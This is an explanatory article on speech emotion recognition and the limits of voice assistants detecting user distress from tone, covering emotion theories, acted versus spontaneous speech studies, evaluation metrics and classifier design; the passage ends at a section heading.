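# Detecting user distress from the voice: speech emotion recognition in voice assistants

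## What would it mean for a voice assistant to detect distress?

Speech emotion recognition software assigns an emotion label or score to a recording of speech. Researchers have tried it on call-centre recordings and in mental health assessment, and some want to build it into voice assistants, the programs that people talk to on phones, smart speakers and telephone lines. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* that an assistant that recognises a user's emotional state could adjust its replies and earn more trust. Such an assistant might notice a user's distress even when the user does not mention it.

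Suppose an assistant reads out a weather forecast and asks whether the user needs anything else. The user answers, "No, I'm fine," in a flat voice. The words close the conversation, but the tone might be a reason to keep it open, or it might come from tiredness, a head cold or the way this person always talks. *CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase to explain what therapists listen for: "I'm fine" in a flat, withdrawn voice signals something different from "I'm fine" spoken calmly and steadily. But a therapist knows the patient and can wait for the next sentence, while the assistant has to decide at once whether to respond to the words or the tone.

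Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested a starker version in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*. An AI system plays a 911 dispatcher who calls back after an emergency call drops. The caller is crying but insists that nothing is wrong. A dispatcher going only by the words would hang up, but the expected response is to send someone to confirm that the caller is safe.

Both cases depend on prosody, which is how a speaker says something, as distinct from the words. It includes pitch, loudness, rhythm, pauses and voice quality. Prosody can reverse the meaning of the words, as in sarcasm, an example from *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test of empathy in AI models.

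### What "distress" can refer to

Medical definitions of distress are broad. The National Cancer Institute's *distress* entry covers emotional, social, spiritual or physical suffering that may leave a person sad, afraid, depressed, anxious or lonely. *Distress, Psychological*, an entry in NCBI's US government medical database, describes a negative emotional state with physical or emotional discomfort, pain or anguish. For a voice assistant, the useful definition is suffering that may call for support. This still includes states from acute upset to suicidal crisis, whose differences greatly affect detection.

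A passing upset follows an argument or bad news and may be gone by the evening. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) overview *Depression*, a depressive episode differs from regular mood changes and involves low mood or a loss of pleasure or interest for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. A suicidal crisis is a period when a person is in danger of acting on suicidal thoughts. Depression raises the risk of suicide, as WHO notes, but a diagnosis of depression does not mean someone is in crisis today, and people without one can also reach a crisis.

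Distress can mean being upset, being in a depressive episode, or being in a suicidal crisis, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. A person in a depressive episode may laugh at a joke, and a person with no mental illness may sob over a lost phone. Software that perfectly distinguished sobbing from laughter would correctly identify who was upset, but if it treated sobbing as a sign of depression, it would be wrong about both people. Researchers would also need different information to test each kind of detector. Listeners can rate how upset someone sounds in a ten-second clip, but establishing a depressive episode requires asking about the past two weeks, and establishing a suicidal crisis requires knowing what the person is thinking of doing.

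An accuracy figure for "distress" means little unless the reader knows how distress was measured. Hu and colleagues, for example, took 1,802 patient turns from 96 public recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. Half of the turns last under ten seconds. The recordings are educational role-plays and case walk-throughs, with no real patients. An AI model listened to each turn and described the speaker's emotional state, and software matched the description to the nearest of five levels, from "calm, at ease" to "overwhelmed with intense emotional distress". Five experts then rated 194 of the clips as a check. A detector that reproduced every label would have learned how distressed a role-player seemed in each turn. That may be a reasonable stand-in for a passing upset, but it doesn't test whether software can recognise depression or suicide risk.

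### Three labels for one clip

Even for a passing upset, "the emotion in the recording" has no single meaning. Imagine that a researcher asks a volunteer to read the sentence "The train leaves at nine" sadly. Five listeners, who do not know the instruction, hear the clip. Three of them choose fear and two choose sadness. The volunteer then tells the researcher that the reading was mildly boring. The clip now has three labels:

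- sadness is the intended emotion, the one that an actor or reader has instructions to portray;
- fear is the perceived emotion, the one that listeners judge the speaker to be expressing;
- boredom is the felt emotion, what the speaker experiences, which researchers usually measure by asking the speaker.

None of these is a mistake. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, call them "observations of different constructs" and argue that anyone reporting a classifier's score should state which one the classifier was predicting. They use Emozionalmente, a set of 6,902 acted Italian clips with two of the three: the emotion each speaker had to portray and the votes of five listeners.

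A perceived label also depends on how researchers combine listeners' votes. If three listeners choose joy and two choose surprise, researchers usually record joy and discard the minority votes. Giordano and colleagues compare this with keeping the proportions, 0.6 for joy and 0.4 for surprise. When two emotions tie, the single-label method needs an outside rule. Giordano and colleagues use whichever category comes first in a fixed list, which makes the experiment repeatable but provides no information about the clip.

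Felt emotion is harder to collect, and it matters when speakers are asked about it. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) uses two collections in which speakers rated their own emotions. In one, they did so just after finishing a monologue. In the other, actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which puts them partly in an observer's position. Speakers' own reports can also be wrong. Some people struggle to name what they feel, and a person who tells an assistant "I'm fine" may well tell a researcher the same.

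People also feel several things at once. Guo, Francoeur and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition*, showed 97 students short film clips, asked them to describe aloud the scene that had moved them most, and had them rate how strongly they had felt each of six emotions. One participant, after a clip that the researchers had chosen to provoke disgust, reported disgust along with fear, sadness and surprise. (Guo and colleagues write "intended emotion" for the feeling a film clip is supposed to provoke in the viewer. Nobody in their study was acting.)

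An assistant that offers support is meant to respond to what the user feels, but El-Tawil and colleagues point out that large speech collections typically contain only listeners' judgements. Software trained on those judgements learns to predict what listeners would say, so it learns to miss distress that a listener would not notice.

### Valence and arousal

Many studies describe emotions by their position on two scales instead of by name. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Some papers, including one by El-Tawil and colleagues, call arousal "activation". Panic is unpleasant and high in arousal. Hopelessness is just as unpleasant but often low in arousal, and excitement is high in arousal, like panic and rage.

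Distress lies on the unpleasant side of this map, but its arousal can be high or low. A detector that relied only on high arousal would flag a screaming caller, but it would also flag many excited football fans and miss the user with the flat voice. That user's low arousal could indicate dejection, contentment or sleepiness, so the detector would have to estimate valence to tell these states apart.

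The wording of a scale can change what it measures. Guo and colleagues defined arousal for their participants as the intensity of the overall feeling. By that definition, someone sitting motionless with grief might score high on arousal despite low activation.

### Transcript or sound

How an assistant can respond to a flat voice depends first on whether the sound reaches the part of the system that chooses the reply. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for software developers, describes the main options.

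The older design is a chain in which speech recognition turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and a speech generator reads it aloud. OpenAI recommends the chain to developers who want to inspect or alter the text between stages, for instance to run policy checks before the assistant replies. Such a check could catch a user who talks openly about suicide, but in the weather example the language model receives only the user's words, "No, I'm fine." Bartelds and colleagues observe that such a system cannot act on the voice "by construction", because transcription discards the delivery before the system makes any decision. A developer can work around this by running a separate emotion classifier on the recording and attaching its output to the transcript, for example as a note that the user sounds sad. The language model then depends entirely on that note for information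 about how the user sounds.

The other design uses an audio language model, which takes sound as direct input. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction. An audio encoder converts the raw waveform into lists of numbers, a projector translates those into the format the language model works with, and a decoder, the language model proper, generates the answer. Information about speaking rate, voice quality and other "paralinguistic" features can in principle reach the decoder, so the reply to a flat "I'm fine" could differ from the reply to a cheerful one, but the design doesn't guarantee this. The model has to be trained to use tone, and training it mainly to recover words may do little to teach that.

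Some products mix the two. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, one model listens and speaks but hands reasoning to a separate backend, which can be a developer's existing text system. The part that processes the user's voice may therefore not be the part that determines the response, and the backend receives information about the user's tone only if the handover includes it.

### How to score a detector

Researchers score speech emotion recognition in several ways. For named categories, many report accuracy, the share of all clips that the software labels correctly, or unweighted average recall, which takes the share of each emotion's clips that the software found and averages those shares. Giordano and colleagues use both. Others, including Lee in the example below, report macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight, however rare. To compute it, researchers first work out two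 figures for each category: precision (of the clips that the software labelled sad, the share that really carry that label) and recall (of the clips that carry the label, the share that the software found). F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. *I'm Fine, But My Voice Isn't* (Lee, 2026) provides an example with three equally common classes: positive words in a negative voice, negative words in a positive voice, and words and voice that agree. Software that always answers "agree" has a recall of 1 and a precision of one third on that class, for an F1 of 0.5. It scores 0 on the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.167. The equal weighting matters most when distress is rare. If 5 clips in 100 are distressed and the software calls every clip neutral, it is 95% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.49.

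For ratings on a scale, such as valence and arousal, the usual score is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures agreement between predicted and true ratings. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of predictions + variance of true ratings + squared difference of the two means)

The last term penalises software that ranks clips correctly but rates them all too high or too low. If three clips have true arousal ratings of 1, 2 and 3 and the software predicts 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but the CCC is 0.25. Software that gives every clip the same rating has a CCC of 0.

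Developers can't tell from these scores what would happen if an assistant acted on the output. The assistant needs a yes or a no to act, so the developer picks a threshold above which the software raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more distressed users but also disturbs more users who aren't distressed. Four further measures describe the result. In an example group of 100 users, 10 are in distress, and the detector flags 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90.

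| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of users, or of conversations, in which distress is present | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of distressed users whom the detector flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of users not in distress whom the detector leaves unflagged | 72 of 90, or 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are correct | 8 of 26, or 31% |

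The detector correctly classifies 80% of distressed users and 80% of other users, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false. That share rises as distress becomes rarer.

### The chain from feeling to help

A voice assistant can help a distressed user by listening to their voice only if distress changes the voice, the software detects the change, the user is usually distressed when the software flags distress, and the response helps.

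Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, take a similar approach to a milder emotion. They use psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which separates the expression of an emotion in the sound, the listener's perception of it, and the listener's use of it. They made four synthetic recordings of each of 353 tasks, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice, and measured all three steps on the same clips. They separate the steps for a reason that also applies to distress, which is that an assistant's answer alone doesn't show whether it detected the emotion. If it gives the same answer to a calm user and a frustrated one, it may have detected the frustration and sensibly carried on with the task, or it may have detected nothing.

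Their first step, however, starts from a synthetic voice instructed to sound frustrated. With a real user, the chain begins earlier, with the feeling, and some people in distress may not sound any different. Later steps cannot use the voice to recover users missed at this stage. As an invented example, if distress audibly changes the voices of 70 in 100 users and the software registers the change in 80% of those, it can reach at most 56 of the 100 through their voices.

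Whether the alarm is usually right also depends on how many people set it off without being in distress. For example, a head cold can flatten a person's voice. If the software detects that change correctly and raises the alarm, the alarm is still false.

An assistant can also detect distress correctly and still fail to help. It might ask a question, soften its manner or mention a helpline, and any of these could be unwelcome to a person who has just said "I'm fine". Ma and colleagues, who favour emotion-aware assistants, warn that overly intrusive or artificial replies can undermine users' trust. An unhappy user might then tell the assistant even less next time.

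## Does the voice reveal what a speaker feels?

The two main reasons to expect distress to change a speaker's voice are that emotion affects the breath and the muscles that produce speech, and that people who listen to emotional recordings agree on which emotion they are hearing far more often than chance would allow. But many other things affect the same muscles, and listeners can agree and still be wrong about what the speaker feels.

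### How a feeling could reach the voice

To speak, a person pushes air from the lungs through the larynx, where two folds of tissue vibrate and make a buzz. Listeners hear the rate of vibration, called the fundamental frequency, as pitch. The throat, tongue and lips shape the buzz into vowels and consonants. *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication* (Gruber, Briefer and colleagues, 2025) explains that emotion can affect every stage: breathing, the vibration of the folds and articulation.

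A frightened person may breathe faster and tense muscles throughout the body, including those that stretch the vocal folds. Tighter folds vibrate faster, so the pitch rises. Extra air pressure makes the voice louder and adds energy at high frequencies, which gives it a harder sound. In a dejected person, the muscles may slacken and the breath weaken, and the voice becomes low and flat. *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* (Jürgens, Grass and colleagues, 2015) summarises earlier measurements showing that people speak faster, louder and at a higher pitch in high-arousal emotions such as anger, and more slowly, quietly and monotonously in low-arousal ones such as sadness.

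The larynx responds to tension and air pressure whatever their cause. A user who has just run upstairs breathes fast and breaks sentences in odd places. People talking over an extractor fan raise their volume and pitch by reflex, which is called the Lombard effect. A cold can swell the vocal folds and make the voice low and rough. People also change their voices for social reasons. A customer who wants a refund may sharpen her voice on purpose, and a receptionist may brighten his. Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter (2020), in *Good vibrations*, a review of 108 studies of positive emotion in the voice, point out that voices also convey age, gender, health and power.

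Different emotions can also sound alike. Kamiloğlu and colleagues found that happy voices are generally loud, with high and variable pitch, which is close to how angry voices are described. Gruber and colleagues report that intense joy shares acoustic features with panic fear.

Kamiloğlu and colleagues take from research on animal communication a distinction between signals, which a speaker produces in order to communicate, and cues, which inform the listener but were not produced for that purpose. A receptionist's bright greeting is a signal, and a tremor from a tense larynx is a cue. A recording contains both, and software has no direct way to tell them apart.

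### Three theories of emotional expression

Psychologists disagree about how consistent the link between emotion and expression is. Basic emotion theory holds that a few emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, evolved to deal with recurring problems such as predators and rivals. In this theory, each emotion prepares the body for a particular kind of action, which changes breathing and muscle tension and so gives the emotion a typical sound, though individual expressions may vary around it.

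The main vocal evidence for this view is Juslin and Laukka's 2003 meta-analysis, *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, which reviewed 104 studies of vocal expression and 41 of music performance. Voice and music were similar both in how accurately listeners identified each emotion and in which acoustic patterns went with it. A more recent review, *Expressing emotions through music*, reports raw accuracy above 0.7 for music, about as good as for faces and voices. In *What does music express?*, Juslin argues that people across cultures, including traditional ones, recognise basic emotions in voices and perceive them as distinct categories. He adds that it is notoriously hard to retrain someone to express a basic emotion with a different pattern. Retraining ought to be easier if the patterns were mere convention.

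Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, acknowledge that the studies which found a distinct vocal pattern for each emotion tended to use actors. This is a weakness in the evidence because actors are trying to be understood. If actors and audiences share a convention for sounding sad, listeners will recognize the acted emotion correctly even if sad people rarely sound like that.

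In psychologist Klaus Scherer's appraisal theory, an emotion arises from how a person evaluates an event: whether it matters, what it implies, who caused it, whether the person can cope with it and whether it violates a norm. Each evaluation produces its own part of the expression. In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) apply this to the face and propose that observers estimate the separate evaluations before naming an emotion. The theory allows for countless different emotions, with anger and fear as common combinations of evaluations. For example, someone who has just lost a job and thinks the decision can be overturned might speak in a loud, tense voice, while someone who thinks nothing can be done might speak in a slack, quiet one. Appraisal theory can explain why they sound so different even though both are in distress.

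In 1986, Scherer published the vocal changes he expected for different emotions, and Juslin and Laukka later found that the patterns in the 104 studies they reviewed were generally consistent with his predictions. Their meta-analysis therefore supports appraisal theory as well as basic emotion theory.

Scherer and other voice researchers often use Egon Brunswik's lens model, which the previous section introduced through an experiment on frustration. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* explains that the acoustic cues linking a feeling to a listener's judgement are probabilistic and partly redundant. No single cue is a perfect indicator, so a listener who uses more cues is more likely to be right. Different combinations of cues can also lead to the same correct judgement. Sadness might lower one speaker's pitch and slow another's speech, and a listener who attends to both cues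 could recognise sadness in both speakers.

In its simplest form, the model gives the listener's accuracy as a product of three correlations:

accuracy = (how well the cues predict the feeling) × (how closely the listener's weighting of the cues matches the best one) × (how consistently the listener applies it)

The formula assumes that the part of a speaker's feeling that the cues don't explain is unrelated to the listener's inconsistencies. Suppose the best possible combination of cues correlates at only 0.4 with what speakers feel. A listener with ideal weights and a consistency of 0.9 then reaches an accuracy of 0.4 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.36. Training the listener, or software that replaces the listener, can't raise accuracy above 0.4, because that limit depends on how closely speakers' vocal cues match their feelings.

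Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion offers a reason why that limit might be low. In her view, "anger" names a category of varied events with no fixed bodily signature. Siegel and colleagues (2018) give examples such as a driver cutting you off or a coworker receiving the promotion you deserved. Each episode involves coordinated changes in the face, heart and breathing, but those changes suit the situation. Shouting may help with the driver but would not help with the promotion. A theorist of basic emotions would treat the quiet anger at work as ordinary anger that the person is suppressing, whereas Barrett would treat it as another form of anger.

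Studies don't always agree on how emotion changes the voice. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger note that speech rate rises with joy in several studies and falls in others. In *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024) conclude that after nearly three decades of research, the mapping between acoustics and emotional states "is still unclear".

None of the theories implies that everyone in distress sounds distressed. For a distress detector, they differ mainly in what information the software would need. If each emotion has a typical sound, a detector trained on the sound of fear in one group of people could check for it in a new user's voice. If expression depends on appraisal, the detector would need to cover several different sounds of distress. If Barrett is right, it would also need information about the situation and how this particular user normally talks.

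### What studies of faces found

Most studies of nonverbal communication have dealt with the face, and researchers have often compared facial expressions with what people said they felt. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett and four colleagues (2019) reviewed this work and asked whether anyone can infer an emotion from a facial movement, which they call a reverse inference. Inferring sadness from a frown depends on how likely a frowning person is to be sad. That probability can be low even if most sad people frown, because people also frown for other reasons, such as when they read small print.

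They assess the predicted facial expression much like a detector's alarm, by its specificity and its sensitivity, which they call reliability. The result should also generalise across studies and populations and be valid, meaning that independent evidence shows the person really was in that state. They count a rate of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

The predicted facial expressions did not reliably accompany emotions. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, they appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, with averages for individual emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. The intensity of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at .31. Even software that read every face perfectly would therefore miss 78% of episodes if it relied on the predicted expressions. How often an expression appeared without its emotion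 was largely unknown, because most studies did not report it.

Barrett and colleagues also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study, and 25 of 119 in the other, produced the smile with raised cheeks that many researchers regard as the mark of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were.

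The 76-study meta-analysis was an earlier version of *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols (2021), so the later paper updates the same evidence rather than confirming it a second time. It reports an average co-occurrence of .13 between emotions and complete facial expressions, where 1 would mean that the expression always accompanied the emotion. The figure rises to .23 when partial expressions are included. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated at .30 with the intensity of the facial expression. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied between samples.

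Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They calculate that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects in personality and social psychology. Other researchers have found more structure in facial expressions by dropping the fixed list of predicted ones. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyses 45,231 videos of people reacting to what they saw and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

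Witkower and colleagues make a good case that faces and feelings are related. But a correlation of .30 means that one measure accounts for 9% of the variation in the other. A relationship of that size is strong enough to support a theory of emotion, but it is a weak basis for a decision about one person.

These percentages do not apply to the voice. A face can stay still during an emotion, but speech always has some pitch, loudness and tempo. The meta-analyses also tested muscle configurations that theorists had specified in advance, whereas speech software can combine dozens of small changes. A voice might carry more or less information than a face.

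Barrett and colleagues report that hundreds of experiments have found no consistent set of bodily changes for any emotion category. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Emotion affects the voice largely through the body, so this variation makes a single "angry voice" less likely. The evidence is indirect, however, because skin conductance doesn't measure tension in the larynx.

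People asked to pose an emotion matched the predicted facial expressions more closely than people who were feeling it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that poses may reflect people's beliefs about how emotions are expressed. But even actors' expressions vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* finds moderately reliable and specific facial expressions for only three of 13 emotion categories in photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The obvious way to check whether posing also affects the voice is to compare acted speech with spontaneous speech.

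### Acted and spontaneous voices

Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger made the broadest comparison of spontaneous and posed emotional speech up to 2017. They identified 45 collections of emotional speech and obtained usable recordings from 23, a total of 1,877 clips in English, French, German, Dutch and Swedish. Each clip was one sentence from a healthy adult. They excluded recordings that contained only screams, crying or laughter. They relied on the original collectors' classification of recordings as spontaneous or posed.

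Juslin and colleagues argued that researchers comparing posed and natural speech had confused the effect of posing with the effect of intensity. Actors usually portray strong emotions, while recordings of natural speech mostly capture mild ones. They drew on the psychologist Robert Plutchik's model, which arranges emotions on an upside-down cone. Strong emotions lie far apart around the wide end, and as they weaken they converge on a neutral point. Mild irritation and mild worry should therefore be hard to tell apart even if rage and terror are not.

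In a pilot study, three speech experts and three students rated how emotional the speaker sounded in every clip, on a scale from 0 to 4. Posed clips averaged 1.58 and spontaneous ones 1.28. The researchers discarded 106 clips with poor sound, then another 781 because the raters had heard little or no emotion in them, which left 990.

They then drew samples at low, medium and high intensity and ran three studies. In the first, 32 students heard 117 clips and judged, on a scale from 0 to 4, whether each speaker really felt the emotion or was pretending. Spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and posed clips 2.66. The gap remained between clips of equal intensity, which the researchers had not predicted, but it was smaller for intense clips. Intense clips also sounded more genuine overall, contrary to the common complaint that acted speech sounds false because it is overdone.

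The second study compared 428 clips on 13 acoustic measures. In both posed and spontaneous speech, several measures changed with the emotion. Happy voices were higher-pitched than sad ones, for example, and angry speech was faster than sad speech. Emotion affected most measures similarly in both kinds of speech, but the pattern differed on five of the 13 in low-intensity clips and on three in medium-intensity clips. At low intensity, for instance, spontaneous angry speech was faster than posed angry speech. The researchers had too few high-intensity clips of each emotion to include them, so this study provides no acoustic evidence about intense voices.

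The third study did cover intense voices. Seventeen listeners heard the 60 spontaneous clips from the first study and chose among eight emotion labels and "other emotion". For many clips nobody knew what the speaker had been feeling, so Juslin and colleagues could not score the answers as right or wrong and measured agreement instead.

| How emotional the clips sounded | Listeners who chose the most popular answer | Fleiss's kappa (0 = chance, 1 = full agreement) | Most frequent answers |
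|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46% | .17 | Contentment, boredom |
| Medium | 58% | .33 | Anger, happiness |
| High | 72% | .43 | Anger, sadness |

Juslin and colleagues compare the 72% for intense clips with a chance level of 11%, or one in nine. This overstates the contrast, because they identified the most popular answer after counting the votes. If 17 people choose among nine options at random, the most popular option will get about 24% of the votes on average. The 72% is three times that figure and still clearly above chance.

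The researchers conclude that intense spontaneous speech conveys distinct emotions to listeners about as well as posed speech does. This is a fair reading of the agreement figures, with two qualifications. First, listeners in the third study heard no posed clips, so the researchers compared their agreement with accuracy in earlier reviews, where an answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion the actor intended. Second, part of the rise in agreement from mild to intense clips could come from what people said. Raters scored the intense spontaneous clips at 1.52 out of 4 for verbal hints about the emotion, against 0.65 for the mild ones, though both scores are low.

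Jürgens and colleagues controlled the words more tightly. They took 80 short extracts from interviews in the archive of a German radio station, each with neutral wording such as "up to the crossbar". Then 42 actors, nearly all professionals or acting students, and 39 people without professional training re-enacted the same passages, working from the surrounding text and a description of the situation. The clips lasted just under two seconds on average. Thirty-two listeners classified each clip as anger, fear, sadness or joy.

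Listeners picked the expected emotion for 46% of the authentic clips, 45% of the actors' clips and 43% of the non-actors' clips, where guessing would give 25%. Although these totals were similar, listeners recognised anger better when professional actors performed it, and joy and sadness better in the authentic recordings. Pitch varied less in authentic speech, by about 23 Hz, against 31 Hz for the actors and 33 Hz for the non-actors. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that more varied pitch makes acted speech sound angrier and that flatter pitch makes authentic speech sound sadder. But the performers had not memorised their lines, so their pitch may have varied more because they were reading aloud.

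Jürgens and colleagues define "authentic" as unstaged, without any claim about inner feelings. As in the study by Juslin and colleagues, no one measured what the speakers felt. A member of the research team assigned each extract an emotion from its context. Talk about a loss counted as sadness, a celebration as joy, a threatening event as fear and a verbal attack as anger. Some speakers were describing past events, and their feelings could have changed since. A woman recalling a flood a week later might feel relief, or pride at having coped. Listeners who chose "joy" would then be marked wrong, even though they were close to right about how she felt.

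### Is severe distress easier to hear?

Juslin and colleagues' results suggest a reply to the sceptics. Perhaps mild feelings barely change the voice but strong ones change it unmistakably. An assistant could then miss everyday annoyance without much harm, because the users who most needed help would be the easiest to detect.

Intense emotion does seem easier to recognise from the voice. Agreement rose at each step of intensity, and 91% of the answers for intense clips were unpleasant emotions: anger, sadness, fear or disgust. The study may understate how easy extreme states are to hear, since a sobbing or screaming person is easier to recognise than one speaking a complete sentence. Strong emotion may also be harder to hide. Juslin and colleagues cite Paul Ekman, the best-known advocate of basic emotion theory, who made a similar argument about facial expressions.

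Six people decided which clips were "intense" by judging how emotional the speakers sounded. The study therefore found that listeners tend to agree on which emotion they hear when a voice sounds strongly emotional. For the reply to hold, people who feel severe distress must also usually sound strongly emotional. Juslin and colleagues could not test this because they had no measure of how strongly anyone felt.

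Someone who has felt hopeless for weeks might answer the assistant in a quiet monotone. Raters might well give that voice a 1 out of 4, which would place it among the low-intensity clips, where listeners agreed least and most often heard contentment or boredom. Or the researchers would have excluded it as not emotional. Either way, the data would not show how severe the person's distress was.

Some severe distress is probably easy to hear, and a voice that sounds anguished deserves more attention than one that sounds slightly down. But an ordinary-sounding voice is poor evidence that the speaker is all right. An intense voice is also not enough to identify the emotion, because intense joy and panic can sound alike. In the collections they searched, Juslin and colleagues found enough intense clips for a listening test but too few for an acoustic analysis, so developers have few examples of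 the voices they would most want to detect.

### Display rules and deliberate control

People also manage how they sound. Psychologists use the term "display rules" for the social norms about which emotions a person may show, to whom and how strongly. A nurse keeps her voice level while giving bad news, and a guest sounds delighted with a present he doesn't want. To follow such rules, a speaker may weaken, exaggerate or hide an expression, or replace it with another.

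Display rules help explain why recordings of everyday speech contain so little strong emotion. Researchers have often recorded people in settings such as group discussions, where the norm is to stay composed. Juslin and colleagues suspect that intense expression is more common in intimate settings and extreme situations, where people are less willing or less able to control their voices. They regard most everyday speech as partly spontaneous and partly posed.

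It is unclear which rules apply when people talk to a voice assistant. A person alone in a kitchen has no one to impress and may stop managing how they sound. But the judo winners smiled mainly when facing other people, and if voices work similarly, people might express less to a device than to a friend. Recordings of discussions and radio interviews can't settle this, because those speakers had a human audience.

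Faking an emotion appears to be easy. Listeners in the German study correctly labelled the non-actors' clips as acted only 49% of the time, and for anger, fear and joy they did no better than chance. They identified the professional actors' clips more often, at 58%, perhaps because stage training had altered the actors' articulation. Juslin and colleagues' listeners did rate spontaneous speech as more genuine on average, but the difference is too small to identify an individual performance reliably. Jürgens and colleagues take the similarity as support for the view that people can separate expression from feeling. One result for an assistant would be false alarms, because a teenager rehearsing a tragic monologue could sound exactly like a teenager in despair.

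Neither team tested whether people can hide distress. Their performers started from an ordinary state and added an emotion. A distressed person who says "I'm fine" in a cheerful voice has to suppress one expression while producing another, and some of the distress may still be audible. How often people do this convincingly with a voice assistant is unknown, though they have years of practice with colleagues, children and strangers.

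### Agreement is not accuracy

According to Kamiloğlu and colleagues, most earlier studies drew conclusions about how people produce vocal emotion from how well listeners recognised it. Barrett and colleagues similarly complain that researchers studying faces often call a result "accurate" when observers agree with one another, with the scientist's expectations or with the instructions given to an actor. To show that an observer is right, a researcher needs separate evidence of what the person felt.

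Listeners can agree closely and still be inaccurate, as the lens model example shows. Each listener there had an accuracy of 0.36, because the cues were only loosely tied to the speakers' feelings. If a second listener has the same weights and the same consistency of 0.9, and their lapses are independent, their judgements correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They agree because they consistently apply the same rule, such as "slow and flat means sad", to speakers who often do not follow it. High agreement alone therefore does not show that the voices were easy to read.

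Agreement among listeners is still useful evidence. It would be hard to explain why they agree on anger or sadness if the sound carried no pattern, and people would probably stop relying on vocal cues that constantly misled them. Juslin and colleagues similarly argue that in daily life, inferences from the voice are "far from perfect" but right often enough to help people get along. However, listeners in daily life usually know the speaker, can see the speaker's face and can ask what is wrong.

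Measuring accuracy requires asking speakers what they feel, as researchers have done by collecting self-reports during ordinary days. These reports can be wrong, but Barrett and colleagues note that no physiological measure can yet replace them. Without some record of the speaker's state, a study can't distinguish a listener who detects sadness from one who mistakes a head cold for sadness. Agreement among listeners isn't enough, because five people could all label the flat "No, I'm fine" from the weather example "sad" when the user only has a cold.

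## How accurately do classifiers match what listeners hear?

Current classifiers fall well short of matching listeners' judgements. In a 2025 contest on natural speech, with clips divided equally among eight emotions, the winning system agreed with the listeners on 43% of them. Even a classifier that matched listeners perfectly would call the user with the cold "sad".

### From a clip to a label

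A digital recording of someone saying "No, I'm fine" is a list of numbers that trace air pressure over time. At the common rate of 16,000 measurements a second, a 1.5-second clip contains 24,000 numbers. Older classifiers reduced these to acoustic features chosen by researchers, such as average pitch or the length of pauses, and learned which combinations went with which emotion.

Most recent classifiers start from a pretrained speech encoder, a large neural network that has already learned from many hours of speech for some other purpose. Whisper learned to transcribe speech, while HuBERT and WavLM learned to fill in masked stretches of recordings. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, add an emotion classifier to such an encoder in a few steps:

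1. The encoder turns up to 15 seconds of sound into a sequence of vectors, each a long list of numbers describing a short slice of the clip.
2. A small network transforms each vector, and the software averages the results over time, so that one vector stands for the whole clip.
3. If the system also uses words, a text model converts the transcript into another vector, and the software joins the two.
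4. An output layer turns the result into one score per emotion.

The software then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of an emotion = e^(score of that emotion) / sum of e^(score) over all emotions

If sadness scores 2, neutral 1 and six other emotions 0, sadness gets a probability of 46%, neutral 17% and each of the others about 6%. The classifier outputs "sadness", even though the other seven labels together are more probable. For valence or arousal, the output layer produces a number on a scale instead.

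Training adjusts the output layers, and sometimes the encoder, to bring the outputs closer to the labels on thousands of example clips. What the classifier learns about emotion specifically therefore comes mainly from those labels.

### How votes become "ground truth"

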